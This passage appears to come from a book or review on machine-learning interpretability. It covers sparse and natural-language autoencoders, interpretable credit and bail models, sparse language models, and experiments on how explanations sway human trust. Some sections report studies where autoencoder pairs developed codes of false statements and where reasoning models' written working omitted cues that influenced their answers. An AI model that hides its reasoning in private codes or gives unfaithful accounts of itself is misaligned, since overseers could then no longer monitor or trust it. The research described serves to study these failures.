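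A short explanation can also reproduce a model's behavior exactly and still explain little. A short program that tries every line of play reproduces all the moves of a perfect chess player, but someone who asks why the player moved a bishop learns from it only that no other move led to a better result. The program's length is also a poor guide to how hard the game is to understand. Rao equates complexity with the least mental effort a reader needs, whereas Suzuki and Wang claim only that an interpretable explanation must be short, without claiming that being short is enough.

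A count of errors is also not enough to tell which errors matter. The 40 errors in "high debt or short history" concern people who got their loans and may never ask for an explanation. The 60 errors in "high debt" concern people the model refused, and for them the explanation leaves out the fact that might support a complaint about age discrimination. "High debt" may be good enough for a manager who wants to know roughly what drives refusals, since it accounts for 200 of the 260 refusals.

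### What sparse descriptions lose inside a network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks can measure part of this trade-off directly when they describe *activations*, the lists of numbers a network computes between input and output. The sparse autoencoders that disappointed the Google DeepMind team approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Using fewer features makes the description shorter but less accurate, and researchers set the balance by penalizing the use of features or limiting their number.

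Suppose an activation is the sum of three unrelated features with strengths 3, 2 and 1. The squares of the strengths add up to 14. Keeping only the strongest feature recovers 9/14 of that total, or 64%. Keeping the strongest two recovers 93%, and keeping all three recovers 100%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such losses hurt a real model's performance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions as GPT-4 ran. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder's description therefore left out much of the information GPT-4 used.

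Features can produce a good reconstruction without being understandable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards sparse reconstruction whether or not anyone can interpret the features. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and names it. Researchers then test the name by using it to predict where else the feature will be active. A name can pass this test even if it only describes something that tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

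### Descriptions in plain English

A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. They train the pair to make the recreated activation as close as possible to the original, and measure success as

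1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation).

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than using the average. For three versions of Claude, it reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions have also helped in practice. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

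The score does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote and penalising the verbaliser when it drifts from that style. The writing still got worse during training. The rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly steady even as the score rose.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the score tests whether a description *identifies* an activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine a description that names the apologetic words an activation responds to, then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the words alone. If so, deleting the remark about bad news, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

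In the extreme case, the two copies could develop a private language in which each word stands for some direction in the activation. The reconstruction would then succeed even though no human could read the text. Šekrst and Geld present this as hypothetical, and note that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions to look for hidden codes and found little evidence of any.

The same possibility affects the quadrilemma. Suzuki and Wang call a text completely faithful if a fixed program can recover the model's behaviour from it, so a private code could meet that definition just as English could. Their inequality limits how short a code can be, but it does not establish whether the sentences are true when read as English.

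### Readable but false

Experiments have found a less extreme version of the problem, in which people can read the text but much of it is false. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder normally and another using false summaries, written by Claude, in the first stage of training. By the end of training, the two had almost the same reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second one's claims were false.

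The normal autoencoder also did badly. The share of its claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during the training stage that rewarded reconstruction, likely because reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct details. Even when Claude was writing false summaries, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which describes the end of the text, still scored 0.67.

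Both made true claims much less often than the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims were true 64% of the time about themes, 28% about names and other entities, and 24% about details. Yet that autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61. Comparisons between different models are rough, but these figures are no evidence that a better reconstruction means a truer description.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined which claims the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto used a released autoencoder, also for a Qwen model, and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. But the reconstruction stayed accurate when the text was paraphrased and collapsed when Dingeto hid the main content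 words, so it seemed to rely on the gist of the text.

Dingeto also built artificial texts from templates in order to know exactly what was true. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and the reconstructor developed codes made of ordinary but false statements, which the reconstructor relied on to recreate the activation. A reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser relied on the false statements far less, but still relied on the true ones. The false wording therefore worked mainly as a convention between the two copies.

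A very short description can thus be true, and a long, detailed one can score well even if it is mostly false. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". To check this, they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

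That check took a lot of work for a single question, and the researchers had to find the patterns using a substitute model built to imitate the original. But they observed the changed answer in the original model, so the result could have proved them wrong. The word "Texas" leaves out most of what the activation contained and isn't enough to reconstruct it, but it correctly describes one step the model took.

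## Does an understandable model predict less well?

A lender can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining an opaque model by using one that people can read, such as the two rules themselves. The usual objection is that readable models predict less accurately. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees), made the classic version of this objection in 2001, calling the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

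DARPA, the US defence research agency, later illustrated the idea in the announcement of its explainable AI programme with a chart that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no units.

### Models that explain themselves

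Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. A simple model's calculation also serves as its explanation, so the explanation is faithful.

A surrogate can predict a model's outputs well without using the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula can use race to imitate a model that does not use race.

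Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences.

The two had similar rates of both kinds of error, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also create more chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

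This comparison is weaker evidence against complicated models than it looks, because COMPAS is a black box due to its secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. However, Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

A project on New York's electricity grid suggests that readable models can even improve predictions. Rudin's team had to predict fires and explosions in manholes from records going back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in predictive performance. But the power engineers could read the simpler models and spot mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved predictions far more than changing the algorithm.

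Simple models, however, can be hard to find. CORELS weighs errors against length, much as LIME does. With a weight of 0.01 on each rule, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly seeking sparse models took significantly longer to train.

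### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well starts from another of Breiman's observations, which is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose error on the training data is at most

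lowest error of any model of that type + θ,

where θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best decision tree is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is 1%, the set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a large set of models that predict almost equally well is likely to contain a simple one. Suppose a lender's formula multiplies the debt ratio by 2.317. If any number from 1.7 to 2.4 would work almost as well, the lender can use 2 instead. But if only numbers from 2.31 to 2.33 work, the lender can't use a whole number. Similarly, if multiplying rent by zero would work almost as well, the lender can leave rent out of the formula.

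The same argument applies to whole functions. If the set of good models is wide enough, and every complicated function has a simple one close enough to it, the set must contain at least one simple function. Without the second condition, even a large set might contain none, because every simple function could be far from all the good models.

Using this idea doesn't require measuring the set. If several standard methods predict about equally well on a dataset, the set is probably large, and a simple model is probably worth looking for.

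An understandable model that predicts almost as well as a black box can still make many more mistakes. For a bank with a million applicants, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong predictions. Two models with the same accuracy can also treat individuals differently. If each is wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants, but never about the same ones, they disagree on 400 people. A lender that replaces a black box with an equally accurate scorecard may therefore reach the opposite decision on many applicants.

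### Why noisy data favour simple models

Noise here means that the outcome is partly random given everything the model knows. Two borrowers with identical records can fare differently because one of them falls ill. Suppose that two models would be wrong about 2% and 8% of borrowers if records settled everything, but chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes. Then

observed error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × error without noise.

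If ρ is 30%, the models are wrong about 30.8% and 33.2% of borrowers. The gap shrinks from 6 to 2.4 points, so a lender with θ at 3% would accept both. The gap is also harder to detect. In a test on 1,000 borrowers, the standard error of the better model's error rate rises from about 0.4 to 1.5 points.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads analysts to simpler models:

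1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable.
2. Higher variability makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler type of model.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler type, so an even simpler one may be among them.

For the second step, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

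true error − training error ≤ (2/3*n*) ln(*R*/δ) + √((2σ²/*n*) ln(*R*/δ)).

Here *n* is the number of training cases, *R* is the number of models in the set (defined by true error), and σ² is the largest variance of any model's errors. With 1,000 cases, a million models and δ at 5%, the right-hand side is 3.7 percentage points if σ² is 0.02 and 9.5 points if σ² is 0.21. These two values of σ² are roughly the error variances of the better model above, without and with noise.

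Experiments support the other steps. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the trees that did best on held-out data became shallower. When they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees with at most four levels rose on average. On 14 datasets, the share of models that were good, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as trees went from one to seven levels, because the number of possible trees grows much faster than the number of good ones.

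A high ratio alone proves little, however. It compares models only with the best of their own type, so a type containing only one model has a perfect ratio of 1 even if that model predicts badly. The argument therefore depends on the third step, where the analyst checks that simpler models predict new cases equally well. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

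### Results on tables of data

Credit scoring provided an early counterexample to the Occam dilemma. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that models using 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. A readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections on the same data. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

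A scorecard can make exactly the same decisions as the two-rule model. An applicant gets two points for high debt, one for being under 25 and one for having an account less than two years old, and anyone with two or more points is refused.

Scorecards belong to a larger family called *generalised additive models*, or GAMs, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(account history) + *f*₃(debt ratio).

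A person can plot each curve and see, for example, that risk falls until age 40 and then levels off. A plain linear formula can't show that, because its prediction must change by the same amount with every year of age. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict partly because he compared complicated models with linear formulas and with trees from his 1984 program, CART. CART chose one split at a time and didn't search for the best tree overall. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

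Additive models fail when features matter mainly in combination. Suppose young people with old accounts and older people with new accounts default, while everyone else repays. An additive model gives the two groups that default scores with the same total as the scores of the two groups that repay, so no cut-off can separate them. A joint term for age and account age solves this, but 20 features have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, and people can't study a plot for each.

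*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports this weakness on data dominated by complicated interactions, but finds GAMs competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones. But boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on such tables. They add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. They also predict much better than single trees, though they are harder to interpret.

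An older result suggests that simple models predict only slightly less well on average. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that they often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complicated models on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision being made. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods and found that boosted additive models and short formulas found by a search program usually did best at predicting quantities, and that the characteristics of a dataset helped to predict the ranking. They found no such reliable pattern for predicting categories.

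All these comparisons assume that people understand the models labelled interpretable. Bell and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), a study of machine learning for public policy, and found that people did not reliably understand such models better than black boxes. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) cites work by Kruschel and colleagues, among others, showing that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. A designer can therefore sometimes choose the model with the clearest curves and lose almost no accuracy.

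### Language models

Rudin limits the claim about noise to problems where the outcome is uncertain. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate such problems in vision and language. Noise can't be the whole explanation for language, though, since most sentences could continue with many different words. The other condition also fails, because nobody has found a small, readable function that comes close to what a large language model does. Researchers have therefore tried to build language models that people can partly follow.

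In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections for a person to trace. Leo Gao cited the progress made with these models in defence of full understanding.

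The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone, with everything else frozen at its average activity. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

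The part of the model that closes quotations has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies which kind it is. A later component uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

A similar analysis found that a sparse model detected whether one list was inside another by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability did too, so understanding the sparse model revealed an error in models whose workings nobody had examined.

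Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the models easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both interpretability and prediction, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also spent about a day on each of only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

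*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the analysis to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had a meaning that researchers could identify and test, far more than in ordinary models.

### An interpretable model with eight billion parameters

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, chose to make only part of a much larger model readable. Their team at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, which fills in hidden words in blocks of text. Just before the output, it splits its internal state into three parts:

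- known concepts, from a library of about 33,000 that people can read
- unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels
- a remainder that neither kind of concept captures.

The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the text.

Madsen and colleagues describe the loss in predictive performance as small and constant across scales. They trained small models with and without the concept layer, using a wide range of amounts of computing power, and fitted curves to the results. The models with the layer improved slightly faster as computing power grew. They attribute this to the fixed size of the concept library, which hinders small models. The layer makes up 89% of a model with ten million parameters, but 4% of Steerling-8B.

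The curves are too uncertain to show how much predictive performance the concept layer would sacrifice in much larger models. For one type of model, adding the layer lowered the estimated error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters from 1.86 to 1.19. Both versions learned from the same text, so a gap that large more likely reflects an imprecise fit than a real advantage. The results do suggest that the loss in performance did not grow over the range tested.

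On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size, the best of which scored 67.3%. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so these gaps don't measure how much interpretability lowers scores. Steerling-8B's developers also blame a training schedule that hid too many words and their choice of training text, which included little mathematics and code. A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data.

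Steerling-8B also gives up some interpretability to preserve performance. Its developers kept the remainder because removing it hurt performance too much in a smaller test, although the concepts would then have accounted for the whole output. In the version before instruction training, known and unknown concepts together accounted for about 88% of the output scores. Each score can involve up to 160 concepts, far more than the five to nine items that Rudin suggests people can handle at once. The rest of the network, which sets how active each concept is, is as opaque as in any other language model. A user can therefore learn that a concept about medicine raised a word's score, but not how the network came to activate that concept.

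A language model can also write answers that people can check even though its internal workings are opaque. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. Rewarding it only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, the solutions became easier to check but somewhat less accurate. Even a solution that is easy to check may not describe how the model found the answer.

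### Measuring the cost for a particular task

For a lender with a few dozen meaningful features and noisy outcomes, the evidence favours trying a scorecard, a small tree and an additive model before anything opaque. The lender should compare their accuracy on new cases with that of boosted trees, which are usually the strongest competitor. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The lender and its regulator could then judge whether a gain of, for example, half a percentage point in accuracy justifies giving up a model that people can read. The accuracy gap may be much larger where complicated interactions dominate the data.

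For images and language, no model that people can read in full predicts nearly as well as the best neural networks. Small language models can be made much easier to follow, but this takes hundreds of times as much computation. Developers have made the last step before the output partly readable in a model with eight billion parameters, but nobody has directly measured how much accuracy this loses. Madsen and colleagues expect the same design to work for the most capable models, but they are extrapolating from much smaller ones.

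## Do convincing explanations mislead people?

Where no readable model predicts well enough, people depend on explanations they can't check against how the model works. They can judge only whether an explanation convinces them. This would do little harm if convincing explanations were nearly always faithful, or if people still rejected the model's mistakes when given convincing explanations for them.

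### Do convincing and faithful explanations coincide?

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six feature attribution methods on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, short requests such as "find an album" by what the person wanted, and newsgroup posts by topic. To measure faithfulness, Lu and Ma removed the words each method ranked highest and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. To measure plausibility, they had GPT-4 rank the words by importance, in place of human experts, and checked how well each method agreed. On a sample of reviews and requests, GPT-4's rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one researcher.

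Shapley values and LIME did well on both measures. On newsgroup posts, blanking out the words chosen using Shapley values lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blanking out the words GPT-4 chose lowered it by 0.58. GPT-4 had seen only the post and its predicted topic, yet its choices were more faithful by this measure than those of four of the six methods, which examine the model itself.

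Lu and Ma conclude that the two qualities can be complementary, but their measurements support this only loosely. On the reviews and requests, over 60% of the top four words from Shapley values and LIME were also in GPT-4's top four. But these texts averaged seven to nine words, so about half of any four words picked at random would also match GPT-4's. When all the words in a text were ranked, the rankings agreed only weakly.

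In these tasks, a model and a person are also likely to use the same evidence. Anyone who reads "something the true film buff will enjoy" can guess that "enjoy" makes the review positive, and a model that is right on 90% of reviews has probably learned the same thing. The two qualities conflict when a model relies on something no person would, like the hospital's name on the cancer images, and we can learn little about such cases from an average over easy ones.

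*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations written by language models. The researchers measured faithfulness with activation patching, which swaps parts of a model's internal activity to see what influences its output, and had GPT-4o grade plausibility on six aspects, including clarity. Larger models tended to write better explanations, and models trained to follow instructions did well on both measures. But the correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one. The researchers also urge caution because the sample was small.

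*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in both faithfulness and human interpretability from a method that marks where an image classifier has detected a nameable feature, such as a yellow beak. Designers can therefore sometimes improve both qualities at once, but they still have to measure each one separately.

### Language models on their own answers

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. People who rate a model's answers can tell whether an explanation is convincing, but they can't see how the model reached the answer.

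In early tests of self-explanations, researchers added a cue to a question to sway the model, such as a hint that one answer was correct, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues ran such tests in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran them on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and found that this working did not always mention the cue (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*).

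According to Mayne and colleagues, these tests are becoming less useful because the cues seldom change newer models' answers. When a model ignores a hint, its explanation has no influence to disclose, so the test can't show whether the model's explanations have become more faithful. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

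Mayne and colleagues instead proposed the neighbour test, which does not depend on tricking the model. They ran it on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets about health, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The scores varied more by subject than by model, averaging 43% for diabetes diagnoses and 6% for moral dilemmas.

A good score could come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it reflected the model's own reasoning. To check, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Observers did slightly worse with the replacements:

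| Explained model's family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. The advantage is probably real, since it appears in every model family. But the table shows that an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, most likely because language models weigh the facts of ordinary cases similarly, so a plausible account of one model's reasons is usually close to the truth. GPT-4's guesses about BERT worked for much the same reason.

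Self-explanations still fail too often to rely on any single one. The smallest models were the most likely to mislead every observer, but even the larger ones did so 6% to 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed on the same moral dilemma. Explanations improved with size among small models, but models from the largest companies showed no clear trend.

Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who knew the most likely answer to every question could have scored at most 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model, but the actual scores were 36% and 35%. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age, so the failures did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. The models seem to have had the most trouble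 describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

The questions in these tests had only two possible answers, and the models had no clear reason to misrepresent themselves. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would be as informative if the models had such a reason.

### Trust and satisfaction

Experiments on people measure several things that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation, and trust is whether they say they would rely on the model. Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only by observing the decisions people make with a model that is sometimes wrong.

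In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to get people to trust an untrustworthy model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous jail time and failures to appear in court topped the list to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

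In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Match with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
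| Surrogate with only jail time and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students' judgments were reasonable given what they saw. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not help them.

All three surrogates would pass the usual test of faithfulness. The misleading ones could pass because other facts in the records correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can mislead even if its outputs always match the model's. If two features always have the same value, the surrogate can use the acceptable one while the model uses the other.

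Satisfaction is an even weaker guide. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 108 people practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which means the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

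Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people did not rate the useful explanations as more explanatory than the placebos. The data therefore do not support the researchers' expectation that any explanation, even an empty one, would please people more than none, although their abstract suggests they found this. People did score higher on the new puzzles after useful explanations, averaging 0.129 compared with 0.102 after placebos. Scores were higher for fewer moves and faster solutions. For someone who needs two moves, the two averages correspond to about 30 and 48 seconds.

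The group without explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from the group with useful ones. The researchers also discarded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But anyone who had evaluated these explanations only with a questionnaire would have missed the difference between the useful explanations and the ones that told people nothing.

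### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Many experiments had found that people make better decisions when a model explains its outputs. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the model in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone reached 87%. The explanations may have helped simply by getting people to follow the more accurate model.

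To test whether explanations also help people catch mistakes, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people, but many failed the screening, leaving about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help from a model saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument.

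On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

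On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the model was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the model's mistakes were probably obvious enough to make people wary.

On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by an expert found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But the expert explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

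Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with chatbot answers. They gave 308 people eight questions each, all with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They also varied whether Theta provided links to sources.

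| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When no explanation was given, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Jin and colleagues' theorem about plausibility concerns this situation.

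Explanations also discouraged people from looking further. When a wrong answer had no explanation, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it had one.

An explanation's length alone can make it persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate how likely each was to be right. The researchers then compared every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often people had given the right one the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' usual explanations, people scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

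Other participants saw either an answer with only a phrase such as "I am sure", or one with a short or long explanation. The longer the response, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots give long explanations because people prefer longer answers and developers train models on those preferences. If so, training rewards length, which raises people's confidence without helping them judge whether an answer is right.

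### When persuasion helps

Jacovi and Goldberg object to persuasion on ethical grounds, but it can still improve decisions. For a question with two possible answers, the effect of a persuasive explanation on people's accuracy is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*,

where *p* is the share of the model's outputs that are right, *g* is how much the explanation increases acceptance of right outputs, and *h* is how much it increases acceptance of wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment without sources, *g* was 11 percentage points and *h* was 4.6. Explanations therefore raised accuracy by 3.2 points even though half of the answers were wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a model that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be 9.4 points.

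The gain was possible because people rejected a third of the right answers when Theta gave no explanation. Someone who already accepts nearly everything has little to gain from being persuaded. Suppose a doctor accepts 98% of a model's right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones, and explanations persuade the doctor to accept them all. If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor's decisions about which outputs to accept gain 1.8 percentage points of accuracy from the right outputs and lose 2 from the wrong ones.

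One kind of mistake may also be more harmful than the other. With the 90% model and the effects from the Theta experiment, explanations would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong output were more than about 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A missed tumour could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

When the model is much better than the person, persuasion helps, but letting the model decide alone may help more, as with the fake hotel reviews. Bansal and colleagues mention one probable exception, Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 study of book recommendations. It distinguished explanations that promote a book from ones that help readers judge whether they will like it. Readers can add knowledge of their own tastes that the system lacks. But the study did not compare explanations with simpler help, such as showing the title or the system's confidence.

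The benefit of persuasive explanations can also disappear when people no longer have the model's help. During practice, when the chess program recommended moves, people given placebo explanations scored significantly higher than those given none. In the test without recommendations, the placebo group's average score fell by 21%. People given useful explanations kept their scores up, presumably because they had learned to recognise a fork.

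The formula also measures only whether outputs are correct. The bail model predicted correctly for 83% of defendants, so persuading a sceptical judge to follow it might improve the judge's accuracy. But the law students had rejected the model because it used race and gender, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection.

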